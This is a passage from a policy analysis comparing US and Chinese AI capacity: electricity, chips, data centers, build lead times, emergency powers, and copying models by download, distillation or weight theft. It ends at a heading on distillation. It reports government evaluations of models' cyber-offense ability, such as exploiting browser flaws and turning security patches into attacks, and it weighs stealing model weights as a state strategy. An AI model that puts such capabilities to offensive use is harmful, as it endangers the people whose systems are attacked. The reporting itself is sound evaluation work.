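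No reliable figure exists for how much compute Chinese companies rented before the rule, and Epoch AI's estimates of ownership and smuggling exclude it. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new restrictions might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Some of that revenue does not come from Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that they were using a lot of hardware abroad. Rented compute is fielded power only while its owner and the US government permit its use, so it should count for less than chips in China in any estimate of what China could use in a crisis.

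### Data centers

The number of data centers is a poor measure of this layer. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, which is more than a tenth of the American number even without small ones, so the two sources must define a data center differently. Many older data centers are also unsuitable for AI because they lack the electrical connections and liquid cooling that the newest chips require.

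Electrical power and installed compute are better measures, and analysts can partly check them from satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. One American site may therefore hold more than half as much compute as all of China did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 12 percent of Colossus 2's estimated capacity now.

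Other countries are far behind. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had powerful scientific supercomputers, play marginal roles in AI clusters. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 21 gigawatts, or around 5 percent of the world's AI compute, by 2031. Australia, Malaysia and Japan are planning data centers of several hundred megawatts each. Japan and Europe could have reserve capacity, but little of it is in installed chips at present.

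### Talent and data

Skilled people design chips, build data centers and train models. A state can educate more of them or recruit them from abroad, but Clancy and Naugle stress that this takes time and costs a lot. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, cites figures from The Economist showing the United States and China well ahead of other countries in top AI researchers. The figures are based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and count researchers by the country where they work.

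That method makes sense for measuring fielded talent, since a Chinese researcher in California helps an American laboratory. But it misses engineers who never publish, and frontier companies keep much of their best work secret. It also doesn't show how many researchers might return home if politics changed. Patents are no better as a measure. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications abroad, and American patents receive more citations worldwide, but neither fact shows which country could train the better model.

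The two countries are even harder to rank on data. Models learn from text, images, computer code and records of people at work, usually measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Laboratories in both countries can use much of the same public internet, and neither government publishes a usable national total. A total might mislead because quality can make up for quantity. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. Private records from factories, hospitals or armed forces could give one state an advantage in particular uses, but there is little basis for saying that either leads overall.

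### Manufacturing depth

Broader industry supplies the transformers, cooling systems, servers and cables that surround the chips. It also makes the drones, robots and machine tools through which AI could have physical effects. China is strongest here. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites research by the insurer Allianz Trade showing that China accounted for 18 percent of the world's AI-related exports in 2025, ahead of Taiwan with 12 percent and Hong Kong with 11. The United States, meanwhile, sharply increased its AI-related imports.

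Export values exaggerate what a country contributes when it assembles parts made elsewhere. A server assembled in China may contain a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory, and Hong Kong re-exports much of what it buys. The category is also broad, covering $3.8 trillion of goods, or 15 percent of world trade.

China's control of some raw materials gives it a more direct form of leverage. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. Each country can therefore restrict something the other needs, though it is much easier to use such a ban to hurt a rival's industry than to obtain advanced chips.

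### Trained models

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI systems, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model (anyone can download its weights), and found that it trailed the frontier by about eight months (CAISI 2026). The tests covered cybersecurity, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

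DeepSeek itself put the lag at about three to six months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites this alongside other estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months. Both DeepSeek and the evaluator, CAISI, have an interest in the answer, since DeepSeek sells its models and CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls. Their figures differ by only a few months, so a lag of half a year or slightly more in spring 2026 seems likely.

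CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's previous model. Its successor, Kimi K3, looked stronger when Moonshot released it in July 2026. In the company's own results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* This is weaker evidence than an independent test, because Moonshot chose the benchmarks and a count of wins ignores the margins.

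A lag measured in months can also hide a change in the capability gap. If American models improve faster, the same eight-month lag represents a larger difference in what the systems can do. The measured gap is usually smallest on the day a new Chinese model appears and widens with each American release that follows. These comparisons cover only published models, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released.

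China has about a tenth of the world's compute but can come within a year of the frontier. This is partly because frontier laboratories use only a minority of the compute in the United States, so national totals exaggerate the difference between individual training runs. Chinese laboratories can also learn from what others publish. The shortage of chips still matters, because serving a good model to millions of users or running thousands of copies of it requires compute every day. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices explain some of that difference, but the lower revenue also leaves the Chinese firms with less money to buy chips.

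### Where the ranking changes

China leads in electricity and manufacturing, while the United States leads in chips, data centers and, by a smaller margin, models. The scarcer input limits what a state can do, and for China that input is chips, so more power stations would do little for its AI capability this year. They would become far more valuable if Chinese memory production grew, Washington relaxed its export controls or Beijing let in more foreign chips.

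Chips are the tightest constraint on China now. The immediate shortage in its own production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and American and Chinese policy both limit what it can import to make up the difference. The United States is also short of chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI compute because demand had outrun what suppliers could make. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that the company's backlog of orders would prevent the new export rule from reducing its revenue. A chip that Washington keeps from a Chinese customer can therefore go to an American one, so for now the controls shift the balance by more than the chips China loses.

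Electricity could still become a tighter limit than chips for the United States if chip supply grows faster than its grid. How soon that might happen depends on how long each country takes to expand each layer.

| Layer | How it is measured | United States | China | Important third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Terawatt-hours a year; reliable, but spare capacity is harder to measure | Less than half of China's output | Largest producer | The European Union produces less than the United States |
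| Chip design | Market share; approximate | Dominant | Small but growing | Britain and Japan, through the chip designer Arm |
| Chip production | H100-equivalents a year; estimated | Nvidia: 23 million in 2026, mostly made in Taiwan | Huawei: 880,000 in 2026, partly with foreign memory | Taiwan for processors, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography |
| Chips in the country | Share of world compute; smuggling makes China's share uncertain | About 72 percent | About 10 percent, perhaps up to 17 | Germany, Japan and France are marginal |
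| Chips used abroad | No reliable total | American firms own and operate data centers overseas | Rented compute, tightly restricted since November 2026 | Malaysia and Singapore as hosts |
| Data centers | Megawatts and installed compute; partly visible from satellites | Largest site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Horinger has 81,000 | Europe may have 5 percent of world compute by 2031 |
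| Talent | Authors at leading conferences; misses secret work | One of two clear leaders | One of two clear leaders | Well behind the two leaders |
| Data | No accepted national measure | No clear lead | No clear lead | Unknown |
| Manufacturing | Share of AI-related exports; counts foreign parts | Relies heavily on imports | 18 percent, the largest share | Taiwan has 12 percent |
| Trained models | Months behind the frontier on benchmarks | At the frontier | About eight months behind in April 2026 by CAISI's tests | Outside CAISI's comparison |

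## How quickly can a state add computing power?

A government that needs more computing power for AI can take over chips that are already running, build new data centers, add power plants to supply them, or build fabs to make more chips. Taking over chips may take only weeks, while building a new fab for advanced chips takes four or five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the compute an AI company wants adds about a year to the lead time. The company first outgrows what it can rent, then what it can buy, and finally what the world's factories can make.

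### Reassigning chips that already run

Cloud companies can rent out small amounts of computing power almost at once. Customers can often reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, sometimes with only a few hours' notice. Epoch AI thinks this works for purchases of up to about $30 million, which pays for roughly as much computation as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

A much larger transfer took place in May 2026, when SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to open its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, and it had to limit how much customers could use. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported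 that Anthropic would get all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, within the month. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* now lists Anthropic as the only user and puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the compute at Huawei's Horinger data center.

The deal gave Anthropic, in about a month, computing power that would normally take a year or two to build, but it added no chips to the American total. SpaceXAI could give up Colossus 1 because it had already moved its own work to a newer site, Colossus 2. Unless earlier construction has left compute to spare, a state can reassign it only by taking it from someone who needs it.

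Moving a model to another data center is technically simple if the chips are similar. Engineers copy the weights to the new site, load them into the chips' memory and install the software that handles requests. Switching to another maker's chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so a Chinese laboratory that had to switch from Nvidia to Huawei would lose time and performance.

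Reassigned chips are also easier to use for inference than for training. Thousands of chips can answer separate requests without communicating, but in a large training run they have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. A government could not combine servers scattered around the country into one big training cluster in a few weeks.

In a commercial deal, the owner needs a reason to agree. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity that now includes part of Colossus 2, and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. A government would also have to deal with the customers it displaced. Anthropic wanted the extra chips for its paying subscribers, and if the state took them for military work, the subscribers' usage limits would probably return.

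If the owner refused, the American government's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The first lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly, including for software and computing services. The second, the allocation power, lets the president make companies accept new contracts and decide how they distribute materials and services. It goes much further, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

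Cloud companies already rent out compute, so an order for priority access would fit the established use of the act. An order to cut off most private customers would depend on the allocation power and would probably go to court. Companies can normally refuse to supply something they do not already offer, and the law is unclear on whether the government can override this. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had last extended the act through September 2026, so using it after that would require another extension. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that another part of the act, Title III, would also let the government buy chips outright, but it would have to wait in the same queue as other buyers unless it also used its priority.

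Reassignment favors the United States because it has far more chips to reassign. Reassigning a tenth of its roughly 12 million H100-equivalents would provide 1.2 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 now holds. A tenth of China's roughly 2 million would be 200,000, about two and a half times the compute at Horinger. China's quickest gain might instead come from admitting the American chips waiting in Hong Kong, provided they are still there and the sellers can still deliver them.

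### What has to happen before a data center opens

A developer first needs a site and permits. It also needs electricity from the grid or its own generators. It orders transformers to lower the high voltage of grid power, and turbines if it wants to generate its own. Meanwhile, builders put up the halls and cooling equipment. Once the chips arrive, technicians install them in racks, connect them and test the whole system, which is called commissioning. Epoch AI, which tracks sites from satellite images, normally allows 150 days between when a building's roof is finished and when it starts operating.

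Many of these steps can run at the same time. A simplified schedule is

T = P + max(B, E, C)

- T is the time from the decision until the data center works.
- P is the time needed to get land and permits.
- B is the time needed to construct and fit out the buildings.
- E is the time needed to get electricity, including transformers and any turbines.
- C is the time needed to get the chips.

Max means that only the longest of B, E and C counts. For example, the developer of a one-gigawatt site might already have land and permits and order everything on the same day. Epoch AI's usual range for a data center is one to two years, and this example uses two because the site is large. Its figure for buying chips is about half a year. Clean Power Press, a trade site and the weakest source here, gives 24 to 36 months for large transformers. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch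 to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quotes a manager at Japan's Mitsubishi Power who puts delivery of a new gas turbine at up to five years.

| Item | Months | 
|---|---|
| Buildings and fit-out | 24 |
| Chips | 6 |
| Transformers | 30 |
| New large gas turbines | 60 |

These steps would take ten years one after another, but they take five in parallel because the turbines, the slowest item, take that long. Halving the construction time would save nothing, since the slowest item sets the total. If the developer found another source of electricity, the wait would fall to 30 months, the time needed to get transformers. If it also had transformers already, the wait would fall to 24 months.

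The formula oversimplifies in two ways. Some steps depend on others, since crews can't install racks until the hall has a roof and must still install turbines after they arrive. Developers also open large sites in phases, so a country can use part of a data center long before the rest is finished.

The item that takes longest to get can be a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. By the end of 2027 a gas turbine may cost $600 per kilowatt, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. This equals $0.6 billion per gigawatt, little more than 1 percent of the total. Developers would pay several times as much to get turbines sooner, so the long wait is evidence that factories can't yet make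 enough.

### How fast companies have built

Colossus 1 is the best-known example of fast construction. Musk's company finished the data center, which had more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is more informative because it is larger and Epoch AI has a dated record of its construction.

Workers began clearing land there in February 2025, next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that 239 megawatts of computing equipment were running by October 2025, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by June. The company's filings support these figures. The site thus reached a quarter of its current size in under eight months and nearly a gigawatt in less than 16.

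| Site | Counted from | Capacity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | Start of the project | More than 100,000 H100s | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | Land clearing, February 2025 | 239 megawatts | Under 8 months |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | Land clearing, February 2025 | 946 megawatts | Under 16 months |
| Abilene, Texas, used by OpenAI | Start of construction | 1.2 gigawatts | 2 years, as planned |
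| Hyperion, Meta | Start of the project | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years, as planned |
| Horinger, Huawei | Land clearing, October 2023 | 42 megawatts | 20 months |
| Horinger, Huawei | Land clearing, October 2023 | 170 megawatts | 34 months |

Most large sites take longer than Colossus 2. The American sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the first site work to one gigawatt, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). In May, Quartz (2026) counted five sites, each run by a different company, that Epoch AI expected to reach one gigawatt during the year. But companies sometimes drop their plans. OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* recounts, and it still has to find money and equipment for other sites in its $500 billion Stargate program.

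Computing capacity can be announced well before it is built. When Musk declared that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's researchers used a satellite image to estimate that it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. A site's true cooling capacity can be half or twice what Epoch AI's model indicates, depending on fan speeds, although the model has been more accurate than that where the researchers could check it. Such an estimate is still more useful than a press release for judging what a rival has in use.

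Epoch AI measures these build times from when it sees construction or land clearing. By then, the developer has usually found the land and arranged at least some permits, so the conversion time from a government's decision would be longer than the table suggests.

China's slower progress at Horinger is surprising for a country known for fast construction. Epoch AI finds that buildings there took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. Huawei may have had little reason to hurry, since it lacks the chips to fill many more halls. Reports put occupancy in the wider area at about 76 percent, so even the finished buildings at Horinger probably have unused racks. The site therefore shows how fast China adds compute under a chip shortage, but it is weak evidence of how fast China could build with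 more chips.

So far, longer lead times have not slowed the largest American projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Epoch AI's earlier article predicted that growing lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. That could still happen, since the prediction concerns much larger investments.

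### The queue for electricity

Turbine makers have sold most of what they can produce this decade. The American company GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in one quarter, and it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Germany's Siemens Energy had sold out its production and was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Argus, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026). Siemens Energy's backlog was 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi's backlog for large turbines was 35 gigawatts (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026).

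Together the three companies have a backlog of 220 gigawatts. If the world's factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, as Wood Mackenzie's figures imply, the backlog equals more than three years of output. Buyers outside the AI industry placed many of the orders, and many of the turbines will go outside the United States, so the backlog is a poor measure of how much power American data centers will get.

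Manufacturers are adding capacity, but that also takes time. GE Vernova wants to be able to make 30 gigawatts of gas turbines a year by 2030. It expects to have about 80 percent of the equipment it needs installed by the end of 2027, and each new machine then takes six to 12 months to reach its planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The Willow Run factory also took time to reach full production after it opened.

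Even customers that pay early have to wait. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price of nearly 8 gigawatts of equipment for the Japanese investor SoftBank's project in Ohio, but it does not expect large shipments until 2028 and 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that one developer paid $25 million just to reserve a delivery slot.

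Colossus 2 avoided much of the wait by using turbines that other firms already owned or could get quickly. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* describes a joint venture between xAI and Solaris, a company that leases out generating equipment and also appeared to borrow capacity from third parties. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for Musk's sites by mid-2027. The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. Other developers have bought converted jet engines, including some that once powered Boeing 767s.

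Leasing turbines, like reassigning chips, draws on a limited stock. It works very well for one company in a hurry, but there are too few spare turbines for a government to power twenty sites like Colossus 2 this way. Most large developers still depend on the grid. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* contrasts the Memphis sites with Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater, which rely entirely on utilities.

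Local opposition can stop a project even when the equipment is available. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centers. According to War on the Rocks, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on the largest new data centers, saying residents should not have to pay for power lines built for demand that might never appear. Companies can move to friendlier states. Texas attracts them with plentiful gas and lighter regulation, but building many projects there concentrates demand on one grid.

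A war would increase competition for electricity. War on the Rocks cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that the PJM grid region contains half of American aluminum capacity and 31 percent of steel capacity. If the United States mobilized against a country of equal strength, munitions and drone factories would use most of the additional electricity needed for defense manufacturing. A government that diverted electricity to data centers might therefore slow its arms production.

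Smaller countries have less room to expand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take up about 25 percent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. Each could support a few gigawatt-scale sites, but would have to expand its grid before building at an American scale. China already has the electricity, so this step could take it much less time than it would take the United States.

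### Building and filling a fab

New data centers add computing power only if there are chips to put in them. Companies can usually buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a state that wants far more than existing fabs produce has to wait for new production.

The best historical data on construction come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

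| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918, United States only |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. Over the same period, new projects in China rose from 14 to 95. But construction speed is weak evidence of who can make advanced chips. China built large fabs faster than any other region, but foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC owned most of the advanced ones there. The sample also leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which leading firms often use to add capacity.

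Construction has remained slow in the United States. The engineering company Exyte estimates that building a fab takes 38 months there and 19 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, which reports the estimate, attributes the difference to permits and to American builders not working around the clock. Permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab, according to a 2017 White House advisory report cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

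Epoch AI puts the expected construction time for TSMC's fab in Arizona at about three years. The plant fell a year behind schedule even though TSMC had money, customers and experience making advanced chips in Taiwan. The market research firm TrendForce also reports delays at Intel's plant in Ohio, from 2025 to the end of 2026, and at Samsung's in Texas. All three companies are experienced chipmakers, so a newcomer is unlikely to do better.

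A finished chip factory building still needs hundreds of machines. ASML takes about 12 to 18 months to deliver its lithography equipment. One extreme ultraviolet machine travels in 40 freight containers, spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Engineers then have to install it, adjust it and get it working with the other machines.

The fab's first chips also contain many defects. Yield, the share of dies that work, rises as engineers find the causes. If yield rises from 30 to 60 percent, the fab's useful output doubles without any new machines. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including equipment delivery, installation and reaching a high yield. It estimates four to five years to build a new fab that makes leading chips.

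More money can't quickly increase the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines, because only ASML makes them. A rich buyer could outbid others for the machines already in production, but that would only change which country gets them. To make more, ASML and its suppliers would need more factories, skilled workers and parts. A country could try to develop its own machines, as China is doing, but that takes much longer than building a fab.

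The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how quickly a state can add computing power, since extra processors are useless without it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese plants expand. By then Nvidia's chips would also deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from three. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms supplied to it in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China would need better processors as well. Huawei's main hope for closing that gap is stacked logic, but it does not plan to release its first AI chip with stacked logic until 2030.

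### What emergency powers could shorten

Emergency powers are better at moving one buyer to the front of a queue than at increasing factory output within the next year or two.

| Step | Usual lead time | Main limit | Effect of emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a few thousand chips | Hours to days | Spare cloud capacity | Little left to save |
| Reassign a large data center | About a month in the Colossus 1 deal | Owner's consent, existing customers | Could force access; wide use is legally untested |
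| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Chip and memory production | Faster for the state, slower for other buyers |
| Build a data center | 1 to 2 years; up to 5 for the largest | Electricity, permits, equipment | Faster permits and priority for equipment |
| Get large transformers | 2 to 3 years | Factory capacity | Faster for chosen projects |
| Get large gas turbines | 4 to 5 years | Factory capacity | Faster for chosen projects |
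| Upgrade a fab | About 2 years | Lithography tools, yield | Small |
| Build a leading fab | 4 to 5 years | Construction, tools, yield | Faster permits; little effect on tools or yield |

The American government has good precedents for redirecting goods. It rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used the Defense Production Act to redirect medical supplies and vaccines during the coronavirus pandemic. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* treats AI hardware as something the act could help secure, but suggests saving the act's allocation power for an emergency.

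Washington has begun preparing to use the Defense Production Act for electricity. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Department of Energy authority to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Presidential determinations followed in April, and the areas they covered included power grids, gas infrastructure and coal plants. They let the department offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments without the usual preconditions, as the law firm Akin explains in *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*.

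Purchase commitments could persuade a turbine maker to build a factory it would otherwise consider too risky, because the government would share the loss if demand collapsed. GE Vernova's expansion suggests that the extra turbines would take years to arrive. A priority order could get an existing turbine to a data center much sooner by taking it from the utility or foreign customer that had ordered it.

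Permitting is a clearer place to save time, since a government can change its own rules without waiting for a factory. American federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. A government could also let builders start some work before final approval. Removing all 12 to 18 months of permitting for a fab would be a real gain, but the owner would still have to build it, equip it and raise its yield.

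A wartime government could go further and stop competing construction, as the War Production Board did in 1942. That would free electricians, steel and transformers, and builders could work day and night. Colossus 1 shows that a determined company can shorten construction even in peacetime. Epoch AI thinks a national program with enormous upfront spending could shorten other lead times too, but says there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save.

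American emergency law also gives Washington little power over foreign suppliers such as ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, or over Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, which make many of the world's large turbines. Washington could ask their governments to put American orders first. Those governments might agree in a common emergency, but they would need some of the same equipment themselves.

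## How far can open-weight and stolen models replace a state's own development?

A state that can't wait years for turbines and fabs may be able to copy somebody else's model instead of developing one from scratch. It can download published weights, steal private ones, or train its own model on the outputs of a rival's (distillation). Copying takes far less time than building a data center and training a model in it. But the state still needs chips to run the copy, and somebody has to train a successor to get a better model.

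| Route | What the state obtains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | A complete model to run, inspect and adapt, usually some months behind the best closed ones | Much of the training process, and control over whether a successor appears |
| Distilling a rival's model | Training data that carries some of the rival's skills | A base model, the compute to train it, and any skill the rival's model will not show |
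| Stealing weights | The rival's whole model, possibly an unreleased one | The training process, the people who know it, and the next version |

Running a single copy of a model takes little compute. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone requires 13 of them. Most governments could buy or rent that many chips. Wide use takes many copies, though, so a state's total stock of chips again limits how widely it can use the model.

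A state that obtains a model's weights also learns little about how the model was made, because the weights don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, spend much more on compute for experiments than on final training runs, although they can study what the leading laboratories publish. Good researchers can reconstruct some of what is missing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A state without such researchers can run and adjust a copied model but can't develop the next one itself.

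### The measured lag

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. Their test was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of simulated repetitions of the data. When they required the open model's estimated score itself to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

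The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

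In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability, which matters more directly to a state's security, for two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

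AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has fewer network simulations, and they lack active defenders. It also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

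Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that same July, has not matched it so far. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and gained full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent and never gained full control. In the network simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

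On general benchmarks Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The joint test gives little reason to think he was wrong about hacking, although Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks after he spoke as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A state that relied on the general lag of four months when choosing an open model for its intelligence service would therefore underestimate how far behind the model was in hacking.

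### How a copied model ages

One common measure of capability is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can usually complete. Suppose that length doubles at a steady rate for the leading models. A copied model then falls behind according to

R = 2^((L + t) / D)

- R is how many times longer the leading models' tasks are than the copy's.
- L is the copy's lag, in months, on the day the state obtains it.
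- t is the number of months since then.
- D is the doubling time in months.

A model stolen from the leading laboratory starts level with the frontier. If the doubling time, D, is four months, then a year later the leaders have gone through three doublings and can complete tasks eight times as long as the stolen model can.

| Copy | On the first day | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
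| Stolen leading model, no lag | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Open-weight model, 4 months behind | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| Open-weight model, 7 months behind | 3.4 | 27 | 215 |

A state that keeps downloading new models stays near the first column. A stolen model is better than a downloaded one at first, but open models will match it within four months if they stay four months behind the frontier. A steady supply of new models therefore matters more than the quality of any single copy.

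This measure may mislead, because the copy does not get worse and tasks eight times as long are not worth eight times as much to a state. Much useful work consists of short tasks. Axios quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who says cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less. Better software around the model, or further training on a state's own data, can also extend what the copy can do.

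An old copy of a model can lose value faster in direct contests than the formula suggests, because a rival may use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses the copy could exploit. The copy can still be dangerous where repairs are slow. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the update.

### The distillation disclosures of 2026

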